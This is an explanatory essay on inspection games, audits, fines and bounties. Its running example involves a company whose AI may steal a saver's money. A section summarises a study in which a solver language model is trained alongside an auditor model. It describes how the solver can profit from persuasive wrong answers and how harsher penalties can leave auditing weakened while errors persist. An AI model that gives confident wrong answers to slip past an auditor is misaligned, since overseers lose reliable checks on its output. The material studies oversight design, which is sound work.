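The regulator can solve the problem by buying a single evaluation and publishing the result. With 100 customers, this costs 0.07 per customer, and each customer then earns 25. Requiring every customer to evaluate separately would also keep Bobble honest, but together they would spend 700 on evaluations that all give the same result.

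### Certificates and audits

Bobble could also pay for the evaluation. It earns 2,500 from dealing honestly with 100 customers, so it would spend 7 on a certificate that those customers believed. A regulator can require such a certificate, or it can accept Bobble's word and audit the company at random.

*Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (Jaag, 2026) compares these two approaches in a different setting. A regulator wants to direct a public service to whichever of two groups of producers needs it more. The producers know which group that is, but their representative may gain by lying. The regulator can pay a fixed amount for a certificate that reveals the truth, or it can ask the representative and audit the answer with probability ρ.

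A lie gains the representative G if there is no audit. An audit corrects the allocation and brings a fine of F, which can't exceed what the regulator is able to collect. The average gain from lying is therefore (1 − ρ)G − ρF. For honesty to be better by a safety margin δ, the regulator has to audit with probability

ρ = (G + δ)/(F + G).

For Bobble, G is the temptation of 125, and F is the fine f for failing an audit plus the lost honest profit of 25. Without a safety margin, the formula gives 125/(150 + f), the same rate as for the lottery that requires Alice to evaluate.

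The choice between certificates and audits depends on how much is at stake. Suppose the regulator can collect a fine of at most 100, an audit costs 7 and a certificate costs 4. With the usual payoffs, the regulator has to audit half the time, at an average cost of 3.50, so audits are cheaper. If Alice's savings and all the payoffs double, the temptation rises to 250 while the maximum fine stays at 100. The regulator then has to audit 62.5% of the time (250/400), at an average cost of 4.38, so the certificate is cheaper.

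Jaag finds that this difference should also affect how strictly the regulator limits the underlying activity. In his model, producers' specialization exposes households to risks they can't insure against, so the regulator discourages it with a charge. More specialization also makes lying more profitable, so the regulator has to audit more often. A regulator that relies on audits should therefore set a higher charge than one that relies on certificates, even though both reveal the same information. He proves this for the case where producers don't anticipate how the regulator will later direct the service, and the best policy with certificates allows some specialization but still imposes a charge.

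Unlike certificates, audits also require the regulator to commit to carrying them out, because a regulator that expects every report to be true has a reason to skip them. Jaag assumes that the law binds the regulator to its announced audit rate.

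## Why punishing misconduct may reduce evaluation instead

Alice has not committed to evaluating Bobble at a fixed rate. She hires the programmer only when the risk of theft seems to justify the fee of 7. If a fine makes theft less attractive to Bobble, she can evaluate less often, and in equilibrium she does so until theft is as attractive as before. An audit rate set by law can keep Bobble honest because nobody is free to lower it.

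### The inspection game

The standard model of this problem is the inspection game. A citizen decides whether to break a rule, and an inspector decides at the same time whether to check. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, describe it with four quantities. Breaking the rule gains the citizen g, and getting caught costs p. An inspection costs the inspector k, and catching an offender earns a reward of r. The citizen's payoff comes first:

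| | Inspector inspects | Inspector doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen offends | g − p, r − k | g, 0 |
| Citizen obeys | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

The punishment is larger than the gain, and the reward is larger than the cost of inspecting. As in Alice's game with evaluation, no cell is an equilibrium, so both players randomise. Let x be the probability that the citizen offends and y the probability that the inspector inspects.

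- Inspecting earns rx − k on average and not inspecting earns 0, so the inspector is indifferent when x = k/r.
- Offending earns g − py on average and obeying earns 0, so the citizen is indifferent when y = g/p.

The punishment, p, does not appear in the formula for the offense rate. Suppose that g and k are both 5, r is 10 and p is 6. Then half of citizens offend, and the inspector checks five times in six. If p rises to 25, the inspector checks only one time in five, and half of citizens still offend.

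The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result famous in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), which contrasts two decisions. Someone without an umbrella deciding whether to go out only has to estimate the chance of rain. A driver deciding whether to speed faces police officers who make their own decisions and will respond if more drivers speed. Tsebelis calls treating the police like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy.

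*Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990) concludes that a government that wants less crime should change the payoffs of the police, much as a cost subsidy for Alice reduces Bobble's defection rate. Luciano Andreozzi later described conditions in which rewarding the police increases crime. Becker reached a different view of penalties because the enforcer in his model sets the chance of conviction in advance.

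### What a fine on Bobble does to Alice

In Alice's game, an evaluation costs 7 and saves her 100 if Bobble is defecting, so k/r is 7/100. If the regulator fines Bobble 50 whenever it steals her money, a successful theft earns Bobble 100 instead of 150. Bobble is then indifferent between theft and honesty when Alice trusts it blindly with probability 25/100, or 1/4, up from 1/6 without the fine. Alice is still indifferent between evaluating and trusting blindly only when Bobble defects 7% of the time, so Bobble's defection rate doesn't change.

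But more of Bobble's attempts now succeed, because Alice evaluates less often. Bobble robs her in 7% × 1/4 = 1.75% of encounters, compared with about 1.2% before the fine. Larger fines raise this rate further, until the fine exceeds the temptation of 125.

| Fine for theft | Alice trusts blindly | Bobble defects | Bobble robs Alice | Fines collected per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 7% | 1.17% | 0 |
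| 50 | 25% | 7% | 1.75% | 0.88 |
| 100 | 50% | 7% | 3.50% | 3.50 |
| 120 | 83% | 7% | 5.83% | 7.00 |
| 126 | always | 0% | 0% | 0 |

With a fine of 120, Bobble robs Alice five times as often as with no fine. With a fine of 126, theft stops and Alice no longer needs to pay the fee. A regulator that raised the fine in small steps would see thefts increase until the fine was large enough to stop them.

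Alice's average payoff stays at 16.25 for every fine below 125, because she saves as much by evaluating less as she loses to the extra thefts. Bobble's stays at 25. The regulator collects the fines, so the total for all three rises from 41.25 with no fine to 48.25 with a fine of 120. The gain comes from fewer evaluations and fewer abandoned deals. It depends on treating theft as a transfer of money from Alice to Bobble, and would disappear if a betrayal did physical harm.

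The regulator could instead fine Bobble for failing the evaluation or pay it a bonus for passing. The next table compares these schemes with a fine for theft and a bonus for all honest conduct. Each fine or bonus is 50.

| Scheme | Alice trusts blindly | Bobble defects | Bobble robs Alice | Regulator's average outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 | 7% | 1.17% | 0 |
| Fine for theft | 1/4 | 7% | 1.75% | −0.88 |
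| Fine for failing an evaluation | 3/8 | 7% | 2.63% | −2.19 |
| Bonus for passing an evaluation | 3/8 | 7% | 2.63% | 29.06 |
| Bonus for honesty, evaluated or not | 1/2 | 7% | 3.50% | 46.50 |

The bonus for honesty does the most damage, and it costs the regulator nearly as much as the whole deal is worth. A bonus above 125 would end defection, as a fine for theft would. But no fine for failing an evaluation, however large, can end defection, and neither can a bonus for passing one. If Alice stopped evaluating, neither would apply, so Bobble would steal and she would have to start evaluating again.

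The same fine for failing an evaluation worked well alongside the regulator's lottery, where it kept Bobble honest with fewer evaluations. Unlike the fine alone, the lottery bound Alice to an evaluation rate. A penalty that depends on detection only works if someone keeps evaluating even when misconduct is rare.

### The dispute over Tsebelis's result

The claim that penalties don't affect crime attracted many objections, mostly about when it holds rather than whether the algebra is right. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, argue that the result fails if the policymaker moves first. If police announce a patrol rate and keep to it even after speeding has fallen, a harsher penalty can deter drivers. This is the same commitment as in the lottery, though a police force with a published patrol plan is probably easier to hold to its word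 than a saver like Alice.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's other argument applies even when nobody moves first. They say the result requires discrete choices, such as inspecting or not inspecting, and small changes in payoffs. They compare this to a shopper who can buy either 50 apples or none. If the price falls a little, the shopper may still buy none, but a shopper who could buy single apples might take two or three.

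To see how this can matter for Alice, suppose that there are many savers like her and that programmers charge more when demand is high. An evaluation costs 7 when five in six savers buy one, and the price falls in proportion to demand. A fine of 50 reduces the share of savers who evaluate to three in four, so the price drops to 6.30. Alice is then willing to evaluate at a lower risk of theft, and Bobble's defection rate falls from 7% to 6.3%. The fine does discourage defection here, though only by making evaluations cheaper. (Successful thefts still rise, to about 1.6% of encounters.)

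Tsebelis replied in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) with two more models, one in which the police and the public each lack some information about the other, and one in which they have more strategies to choose from. In both, changing the penalty again affected only the police. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, reports that Tsebelis blamed his critics' different findings on payoffs that don't rise in proportion to what the players do. Such payoffs also drive the example with scarce programmers.

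Franckx tries to settle the matter with a model in which a company chooses among several levels of spending on compliance, and an agency that can't commit decides whether to inspect. He finds that the fines determine which levels the company chooses between, but not how often it chooses each. In an example with made-up numbers, full compliance costs the company 10, partial compliance costs 6, and doing nothing is free. An inspection costs the agency 4 and is worth 10 to it if the company has done nothing, 2 if it has partly complied and 0 if it has fully complied. The fine for doing nothing is 20.

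- If the fine for partial compliance is 10, the company does nothing 40% of the time and otherwise complies fully.
- If that fine is 9, the company behaves in exactly the same way.
- If it is 5, the company does nothing 25% of the time and otherwise complies partly.

Both sides were partly right. Small changes in the fines have no effect on the company, but a large change can move it to a different pair of choices. In some versions of the model, the agency always inspects, nobody randomises, and the fines directly determine how far the company complies.

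#### Inspectors who gain or lose from the penalty

Tsebelis's result also requires that the penalty not change the inspector's own payoffs. If a harsher penalty makes catching an offender more valuable to the inspector, the ratio k/r falls, and so does the offense rate. Corruption can have this effect, because an inspector who takes bribes can demand more from someone facing a severe punishment and so has more reason to inspect. In that case, a crackdown on bribery can weaken enforcement.

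Compensating Alice for theft can leave her worse off. Suppose the regulator fines Bobble 50 for a theft and gives the money to Alice. She now loses 50 from a theft instead of 100, so she is willing to evaluate only if Bobble defects at least 14% of the time. Bobble's defection rate doubles, it robs her in 3.5% of encounters, and her average payoff falls from 16.25 to 14.50. She would be better off if the regulator kept the money. Compensation helps her when the fine is large enough to deter theft, but a smaller payment acts like insurance and weakens her incentive to evaluate.

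#### Players who avoid risk

The economist Manfred Holler questioned whether people would play the equilibrium. He considered maximin as an alternative, in which each player picks the strategy with the best worst case. Bobble averages 25 in equilibrium, but it can guarantee itself 25 by always being honest, so it has no reason to take a risk for the same average. Under maximin, a player's behavior depends on its own payoffs, so in some games a penalty on offenders would again affect offending.

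Playing maximin doesn't make the fine useful in Alice's game, because a maximin Bobble is honest with or without it. A maximin Alice could lose 100 by trusting blindly and 7 by evaluating, so she walks out and there is no trade. The advice is also unstable. If Alice knew that Bobble always played safe, she would trust it blindly, and Bobble could then earn 150.

#### Offenders who differ

Another critic, Gary Cox, suggested that offenders may differ. These differences alone don't overturn the result, because Alice still evaluates only some of the time when the overall defection rate is 7%. They matter when a penalty leaves too few potential thieves to reach that rate.

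For example, suppose that 90% of companies like Bobble would never steal, 5% could take 150, and the last 5% could take only 60. Without a fine, every company in the 150 group tries to steal, along with enough of the 60 group to bring the total to 7%. Alice trusts blindly five times in twelve, so about 2.9% of encounters end in theft. A fine of 40 makes honesty better for every company in the 60 group. Only 5% of companies still want to steal, too few to justify the fee, so Alice stops evaluating. The fine has reduced defection from 7% to 5%, but the remaining thieves always succeed, so thefts rise from 2.9% to 5% of encounters.

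#### More players and repeated dealings

William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook objected that a single encounter between two players is a poor model of law enforcement. Franz Weissing and Elinor Ostrom had similar doubts about extending such results to larger groups. The case of customers who share the results of an evaluation supports these doubts. With two customers and no fine, each customer skips the evaluation 41% of the time and Bobble defects 17% of the time. A fine of 50 for each theft raises the rate at which each customer skips the evaluation to 50%, but lowers Bobble's defection rate to 14%.

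This happens because each customer relies partly on the other. When one evaluates less, the other's evaluation is more likely to be the one that prevents a theft, so she is willing to evaluate at a lower risk. The fine thus changes Bobble's behavior by reducing free riding between its customers, but the share of encounters ending in theft still rises from 2.9% to 3.5%.

A fine is more effective when Alice and Bobble deal with each other repeatedly. Alice can trust Bobble without evaluating it until it steals from her, and then stop dealing with it for good. A theft gains Bobble 150 once, while honesty earns it 25 each time, so Bobble stays honest if the chance of another deal is always at least 5/6. A fine of 50 lowers that threshold to 3/4.

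These objections narrow Tsebelis's conclusion considerably, but a larger fine still doesn't always mean fewer violations. In several of the examples, the fine lowers the defection rate but increases the number of successful thefts, because the drop in evaluation outweighs the drop in defection.

### Populations that learn by copying

People may not calculate the rates that leave their opponents indifferent, but they could still reach them by trial and error. In the evolutionary version of the inspection game, citizens and inspectors copy others in the same role who are doing better. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, write the process for very large populations as

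dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g − py)/Δ

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(rx − k)/(αΔ),

where x is now the share of citizens who offend, y is the share of inspectors who inspect, and α is the number of inspectors per citizen. The constant Δ is the largest amount anyone could gain by switching, and it sets the speed of change.

When crime is common, inspecting is worthwhile, so more inspectors inspect. Crime then becomes unprofitable and declines, so fewer inspectors inspect, and crime rises again. The two shares keep circling around their equilibrium rates of k/r and g/p without reaching them.

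Over a full cycle, however, the averages match the equilibrium exactly. Dividing the second equation by y(1 − y) turns the left side into the rate of change of the log-odds that an inspector inspects, and leaves a constant times rx − k on the right. Since y ends the cycle where it started, the log-odds have no net change, so rx − k must average zero. The average of x is therefore k/r, and the punishment again has no effect on average crime.

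The severity of punishment does affect the size of the swings in offending. With g and r equal to 4, k equal to 1 and one inspector for every ten citizens, a very severe punishment produces peaks at which almost everybody offends. A government that wanted to avoid crime waves would do better with a moderate punishment.

#### When chance can end the cycle

Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that this changes in a finite population. Chance variations in who meets and copies whom eventually lead everybody in each role to behave alike. The system then stays that way because nobody has a different strategy to copy. To measure how often crime dies out, they ran 100,000 simulations for each set of payoffs, with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. Half the citizens began by offending, and half the inspectors began by inspecting.

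Crime almost always died out when the punishment was very large, and it also died out when the punishment was only slightly larger than the gain from crime. At levels in between, criminals often took over the whole population. A light penalty works because nearly all the inspectors end up inspecting during the cycle of crime and inspection. A chance event can then eliminate the few who don't, and crime is no longer worthwhile once every inspector inspects.

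The paper's title refers to the result for large punishments, but that result rests on two features of the model that seem doubtful. One is the copying rule, which divides every difference in payoff by Δ. A huge punishment makes Δ huge, so inspectors become extremely slow to stop inspecting when it is no longer worthwhile, while citizens who get caught still switch quickly. It isn't clear why a longer prison sentence for thieves should make the police slower to change their behavior. The other is that nobody ever tries a strategy that has died out. After crime disappears, inspectors have no reason to keep inspecting, and a single citizen who thought of stealing would find it profitable.

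A version of the paradox also returns in the model when inspectors are much rarer than citizens, as they usually are. The inspectors then all settle on the same strategy long before the citizens do, and the outcome depends on whether crime starts above or below k/r. If it starts above, inspecting is worthwhile, so all the inspectors do it and crime dies out. If it starts below, all the inspectors stop inspecting and every citizen becomes a criminal. The size of the punishment again doesn't matter in this limit, which Ishikawa and Fontanari acknowledge partly vindicates the original result.

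### What people do in the laboratory

The prediction is easy to test because only the punishment has to change. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) had 196 students from the University of Leipzig play the game for money. The students first earned some money in a quiz. Half of them then became citizens who could steal from each other, and the other half became inspectors. Rauhut and Junker analyze the same experiment further.

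In each of 30 rounds, a computer put participants in new groups of two citizens and two inspectors. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10, so each theft destroyed 5 points. Each inspector could spend 5 points to find out whether one particular citizen had stolen, and received 10 points if the citizen had. A caught thief lost 6 points in one half of the session and 25 in the other, and the order varied across groups.

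In equilibrium, the theft rate would stay at 50% when the punishment rose, while the inspection rate would fall from 83% to 20%. The observed figures below cover the middle half of the rates across 15 rounds.

| Punishment | Predicted theft | Observed theft | Predicted inspection | Observed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| 6 points, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
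| 25 points, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| 25 points, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |

Inspectors inspected less when the punishment was heavy, which Tsebelis predicted and the simple view of deterrence does not. Rauhut's 2006 slides, *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game*, estimate that heavy punishment reduced inspection by about 15 percentage points, where the theory predicts 63, and theft by about 21 points, where the theory predicts no change.

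Given how often inspectors checked, it made sense for citizens to respond to the punishment. Theft earned an average of 5 − 0.55 × 6 = 1.7 points under the light punishment, when inspectors checked about 55% of the time, but lost 3.75 points under the heavy one, when they checked about 35% of the time. Neither side played perfectly, since many citizens stole anyway and many inspectors paid for inspections that lost money on average.

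Part of the explanation may be that the inspectors had little at stake. According to the slides, a citizen's point was worth 10 cents and an inspector's only 2 cents, so a successful inspection earned a net 10 cents, compared with 50 cents for an undetected theft. With so little to gain, inspectors may not have bothered to work out when inspecting was worthwhile. The experiment is good evidence that harsher punishment can deter people when inspectors respond sluggishly, but weaker evidence of how professional inspectors respond.

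Rauhut and Junker tried to reproduce the pattern with simulated players who learn from experience. When the players' decisions had no randomness, they matched the equilibrium on average, and punishment had no effect on theft. Adding randomness only to their beliefs about the other side did not make them fit the data. Players whose decisions were roughly half calculation and half noise fit best. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational, which reverses the usual argument that irrational criminals ignore penalties. They acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of noise they chose. Rauhut also found that participants learned slowly, so 15 rounds may have been too few for them to approach the equilibrium.

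#### Fines compared with bonuses

*Encouraging compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) tested whether an authority should fine people who break a standard or reward those who meet it. In the experiment, workers chose between high and low effort, and employers could pay to inspect them. Standard theory predicts that fines reduce shirking and bonuses increase it.

The prediction makes sense if the employer receives the fines and pays the bonuses. Fines make an inspection more valuable to the employer, so inspecting is worthwhile even when workers shirk less. Bonuses make an inspection more expensive, so workers must shirk more before the employer has reason to inspect. Similarly, if Alice had to pay Bobble 5 whenever it passed an evaluation, evaluating an honest Bobble would cost her 12 instead of 7, and Bobble's defection rate would rise from 7% to 11.4%.

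*Bankers, beware*, a research briefing on the experiment, reports that joint earnings were 19% higher with fines than with bonuses, and that bonuses did not get people to work harder. Employers gained from fines, while workers earned less than they did without them. When employers may reward or punish as they see fit, whether or not they inspect, rewards do better than sanctions. So bonuses seem to have done poorly because they were tied to a costly inspection, not because rewards are generally weak.

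These results support the theory's most important point for a regulator, that the effect of a penalty depends on how it changes the inspector's incentive to evaluate. They don't show that a fine that Bobble pays to the regulator would reduce defection, because it would give Alice no extra reason to evaluate.

Changing the inspector's incentives doesn't always change the offense rate either. In *How policing incentives affect crime, measurement, and justice* (Adamson and Rentschler, 2025), participants played police officers, who could patrol or investigate, or civilians, who could produce or steal. When officers faced more severe reprimands for punishing innocent people, they made fewer such mistakes and civilians earned more, but crime stayed the same.

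### Training an AI model together with its auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to training language models. One model, the solver, answers a question, and another, the auditor, decides whether to challenge the answer. Both models are trained with rewards, so changing the rewards changes how they behave.

The solver gets some benefit Ω from giving a persuasive but wrong answer, because ordinary training can encourage confident guessing. It receives a reward of r_A if an audit finds its answer good, or if there is no audit, and a lower reward of r_M if an audit finds it bad. The auditor pays r_audit for each audit, earns r_catch for exposing a bad answer and loses a further r_fp for challenging a good one. In equilibrium,

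probability of a good answer = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)

probability of an audit = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

If false alarms carry no extra penalty, bad answers occur with probability r_audit/r_catch, which again equals k/r. Punishing the solver more severely widens the gap between r_A and r_M, which reduces auditing but leaves the rate of bad answers unchanged. A developer might then see a solver that seems reliable and an auditor that has largely stopped checking.

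A developer would most like the solver to always answer well and the auditor to rarely intervene, but this isn't an equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues propose keeping the models near this outcome by changing the rewards during training. Models adjust gradually, so a controller can raise the auditor's rewards when oversight weakens and lower them later, before either model has fully adapted.

They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, a small coding model. The solver could write a program or decline to answer. The auditor could write one test that it expected the program to fail, or write no test. After each round of training, the controller picked one of eight sets of rewards for the next round, favoring those that had produced good results but still trying the others. The table shows how often the solver submitted a wrong program on held-out problems.

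| Training method | Wrong programs, as a share of all attempts and refusals |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, reward only for correctness | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |

On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the model trained with changing rewards submitted wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for the model rewarded only for correctness. The programs it submitted were also more likely to be correct than the other models'. But it declined to answer much more often, so it solved fewer problems than the model rewarded only for correctness. It also did worse than the untrained model by the developers' own scoring of outcomes.

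The improvement is large, but each method had only one training run, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect the theory describes. Isolating it would require raising only the solver's penalty and checking whether the auditor challenged the solver less often. The auditor is also unusually easy to reward in coding tasks, because running the program shows whether a challenge was justified.

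## Rewarding evaluators for the violations they find

A regulator can reward Alice instead of punishing Bobble, either with a cost subsidy for every evaluation or with a bounty, which she receives only when an evaluation shows that Bobble would steal. The bounty makes violations valuable to Alice, although it sounds like better value because the regulator pays only for results. How much damage that incentive does depends largely on whether Bobble, before choosing its AI, can see how often Alice evaluates.

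### The same effect for the same money

Suppose first that Bobble can't see this, and that the regulator pays Alice a bounty of b each time she catches a thieving AI. Evaluating then earns her 18 if Bobble is honest and b − 7 if it isn't. If q is again the probability that Bobble defects, she is indifferent between evaluating and trusting blindly when

25 − 125q = 18(1 − q) + (b − 7)q, or q = 7/(100 + b).

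She still evaluates five times in six, because Bobble's payoffs haven't changed. The table pairs each bounty with the cost subsidy that has the same effect on Bobble.

| Bounty | Equivalent cost subsidy | Bobble defects | Regulator's outlay, either way | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7% | 0 | 16.25 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 6.5% | 0.43 | 16.90 |
| 100 | 3.50 | 3.5% | 2.92 | 20.63 |
| 600 | 6.00 | 1% | 5.00 | 23.75 |

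The outlays match because each evaluation has to be worth 7 to Alice. When Bobble defects 3.5% of the time, an evaluation saves her 3.5 on average, so the regulator has to supply the other 3.5, either as a guaranteed payment or as a 3.5% chance of 100.

A subsidy slightly above 7 ends defection altogether. No bounty can do that, because Alice would earn nothing from it if Bobble never defected. But any bounty above 7 removes the equilibrium in which Alice walks out. She can then profit from testing even a company she is sure will steal, so she never does better by leaving. A bounty of 8 does this for 0.43 per encounter, while a subsidy that does the same costs slightly more than 7.

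The regulator could also make Bobble pay the bounty, as a fine for failing the evaluation. With a fine of 100 that goes to Alice, Bobble defects 3.5% of the time and the regulator spends nothing. But Alice now evaluates only half the time, so successful thefts rise from 1.17% of encounters to 1.75%. A fine of 500 lowers that to 0.94%.

### An evaluator that sets its rate in advance

Andreozzi's result, that rewarding the police can increase crime, comes from a version of the inspection game in which the inspector commits in advance to an inspection rate that offenders can see.

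To derive the condition, suppose an inspection costs the inspector k, and the inspector earns a bounty r for each violation caught and suffers harm h for each one missed. Let y be the deterrent rate, the inspection rate above which people obey and below which they offend.

- If the inspector inspects slightly more often than y, everybody obeys, and the inspector's payoff is about −ky.
- If the inspector inspects slightly less often than y, everybody offends, and the payoff is about −ky + yr − (1 − y)h.

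The inspector therefore deters violations only if

(1 − y)h > yr.

The inspector does almost the same amount of inspecting whether it deters violations or tolerates them, so the cost of inspecting doesn't affect its choice. A cost subsidy therefore gives it no reason to tolerate violations, but a large enough bounty does. If the deterrent rate is 5/6, the bounty has to exceed a fifth of the harm. If the rate is 1/5, the bounty has to exceed four times the harm. Harsher penalties lower the deterrent rate, so in this version they can reduce violations by making deterrence more attractive to the inspector.

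Alice has slightly more to lose than this inspector, because honest dealing also earns her 25. If she commits to a rate just above 5/6, she gets 19.17. If she commits to a rate just below it, Bobble always steals, and she gets

5/6 × (b − 7) − 1/6 × 100 = 5b/6 − 22.5.

The second payoff is larger once the bounty exceeds 50.

| Bounty | Bobble defects if Alice can't commit | Bobble defects if Alice commits to a rate |
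|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 0% |
| 40 | 5% | 0% |
| 60 | 4.4% | 100% |

With a bounty of 60, a committed Alice earns 27.5 per encounter, and the regulator pays 50 to keep Bobble stealing.

#### Evaluators with a reputation

A patient evaluator may not need a formal commitment, since companies can learn its habits from its record. Suppose Alice deals with a different company each time, and each one can see whether she has ever skipped an evaluation. If she never has, the company expects an evaluation and is honest. Once she skips one, all later companies go back to the equilibrium in which they defect 7% of the time.

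Without a bounty, an evaluator who skips an evaluation gains 7 once but loses 1.75 in every later deal, the difference between 18 and 16.25. She keeps evaluating if the chance of another deal is always at least 80%. A cost subsidy of 3.5 halves both the gain and the loss, so the threshold stays at 80%.

A bounty leaves the gain at 7 but reduces the loss, because the evaluator earns more when some theft occurs. With a bounty of 10, the chance of another deal has to be at least 88%. With a bounty of 25, she earns as much after losing her reputation as before, so she has no reason to protect it. Bobble's defection rate then rises from 0 to 5.6%.

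With a bounty above 50, a patient evaluator might build a reputation for checking slightly too rarely. Alice would find this hard to keep up, since one time in six she would have to trust companies without checking them, knowing that they would rob her. It seems more plausible for a police force, which can neglect part of its territory without being the victim of the crimes there.

### When the third party sees only detections

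Regulators may pay for detections because they can't measure anything else. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) models an authority that hires an inspector to monitor a large population. The authority sees how many offenders the inspector catches, but not how closely the inspector monitors people or how many of them offend. People know the monitoring rate, which is the chance of catching each offender, and they offend if they would gain more than the expected fine.

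In the paper's simplest example, people's gains from offending are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a fine of 1 and a monitoring rate of 40%, the expected fine is 0.4. The 60% of people who would gain more than that offend, and the inspector catches 40% of them, or 24% of the population.

| Monitoring rate | Offenders, fine of 1 | Detections, fine of 1 | Offenders, fine of 2 | Detections, fine of 2 |
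|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 80% | 8% |
| 25% | 75% | 18.75% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 60% | 24% | 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 40% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 0% | 0% |

Detections rise with monitoring at first, then fall because close monitoring leaves few offenders to catch. With a fine of 1, detections peak at a monitoring rate of 50%.

Suppose the authority wants a monitoring rate of 60%. It can offer a large reward for catching exactly 24% of the population, but the inspector can also catch 24% by monitoring at 40%, which takes less effort, and the authority can't tell the difference. Buechel and Muehlheusser prove that the inspector always chooses the lowest rate that produces a given number of detections, whatever the reward. Even with unlimited money for rewards, the authority therefore can't get a rate above 50%, and at least half of the population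 offends.

Doubling the fine doesn't help, because detections then peak at a monitoring rate of 25%, where half the population still offends. Buechel and Muehlheusser suggest that in other cases a higher fine could weaken deterrence. But their formulas imply that the higher fine and the lower monitoring rate cancel exactly whenever detections peak below full monitoring, so the smallest achievable share of offenders stays the same. That share depends on how much people gain from offending. In one of their examples, where nearly everybody gains a lot, it is 91% of the population.

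A higher fine can still save the authority money. If the inspector's costs rise with the square of the monitoring rate, doubling the fine from 1 to 2 cuts the cost of the bounties needed to hold offending at 75% by three quarters.

#### Inspectors who care about crime

The results change if the inspector wants to prevent crime for its own sake. Let c be the inspector's cost of full monitoring, and let β be what the inspector would lose, in personal distress or otherwise, if everybody offended. With a fine of 1 and a bounty of r for each detection, Buechel and Muehlheusser find that the inspector chooses a monitoring rate of

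(r + β)/(2(r + c)),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1.

| Bounty per detection | Inspector indifferent to crime (β = 0) | Mildly motivated (β = 0.5c) | Strongly motivated (β = 1.5c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| c | 25% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 4c | 40% | 45% | 55% |

A bounty for detected violations makes the first two inspectors work harder and the third work less. The third is strongly motivated and already monitors so closely that few people offend. This inspector can catch more offenders only by letting more people offend, so the bounty rewards monitoring less.

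To get this inspector to monitor at 90%, the authority would have to charge 0.375c for each offender caught. Such an inspector may also monitor more closely than society wants. Buechel and Muehlheusser give the example of an overzealous official who deters every minor parking offense.

An authority that doesn't know whether its inspector is weakly or strongly motivated could find out by making monitoring slightly more expensive. Either kind of inspector would monitor less, but detections would fall under a weakly motivated one and rise under a strongly motivated one. Measuring the violations independently is a better solution. Buechel and Muehlheusser give the example of school authorities, which can't tell from a school's own grades whether its pupils have learned much. Many German states have introduced statewide tests that allow a direct comparison.

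### The case for bounties

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed extending bounties to much of law enforcement. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) describes the plan as one in which private firms would investigate offenses and prosecute offenders, and the first to succeed would keep the whole fine. A firm that lost its case would pay the defendant's legal costs. Becker and Stigler mainly wanted to prevent bribery, since an enforcer who keeps the fine has no reason to accept a smaller bribe.

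The idea had precedents. For centuries England had no public prosecutors, and Parliament, towns and private firms paid bounties for convicting criminals. When the punishment was a fine, the Crown and the enforcer shared it. England gradually gave up this system in the nineteenth century. Landes and Posner also count the American class action as a form of private enforcement, because the lawyers who bring it are paid largely out of what they recover.

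#### One enforcer or many

Competition can remove the ceiling on monitoring. Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, compares a single private enforcer with an industry of competing ones. In his example, the fine takes everything an offender owns, the gains from offending range evenly from zero up to that amount, and catching every offender would cost a quarter of it per head of population. His formulas give these detection rates:

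| Bounty, as a multiple of the fine | Single enforcer detects | Competing enforcers detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 2.5 | 45% | 90% |
| 10 | 48.75% | 97.5% |

A single enforcer never goes above 50%, because deterring more people would leave it fewer offenders to catch. Garoupa and Klerman, in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, call this the strategic effect. A small firm among many keeps the whole bounty for each extra offender it catches, while its rivals bear almost all of the loss of future offenders. Competing firms therefore keep expanding until they make no profit.

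Polinsky shows that a suitable bounty can lead a competitive industry to enforce at, or very near, the level that is best for society. No payment based on detections can do this for a single enforcer when the harm from offenses is large and nearly everyone can be deterred. But the bounties that competitors need may exceed the fine, which gives enforcers a reason to stage offenses.

#### Too much enforcement or too little

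Landes and Posner mainly object that private enforcement would be excessive. In Becker's model, the government sets high fines so it can spend less on catching people, but an enforcer who keeps the fine would spend more when the fine is higher. A tax on the enforcer's reward would correct this, but it would also restore the incentive to take bribes.

Polinsky finds the opposite problem when offenses are very harmful. Society may then want to deter almost everybody, but successful deterrence produces too few fines to cover a private firm's costs. A government can run enforcement at a loss, so if the harm is large enough, public enforcement is better even when it is much more expensive. For evaluations meant to prevent disasters, this case matters most.

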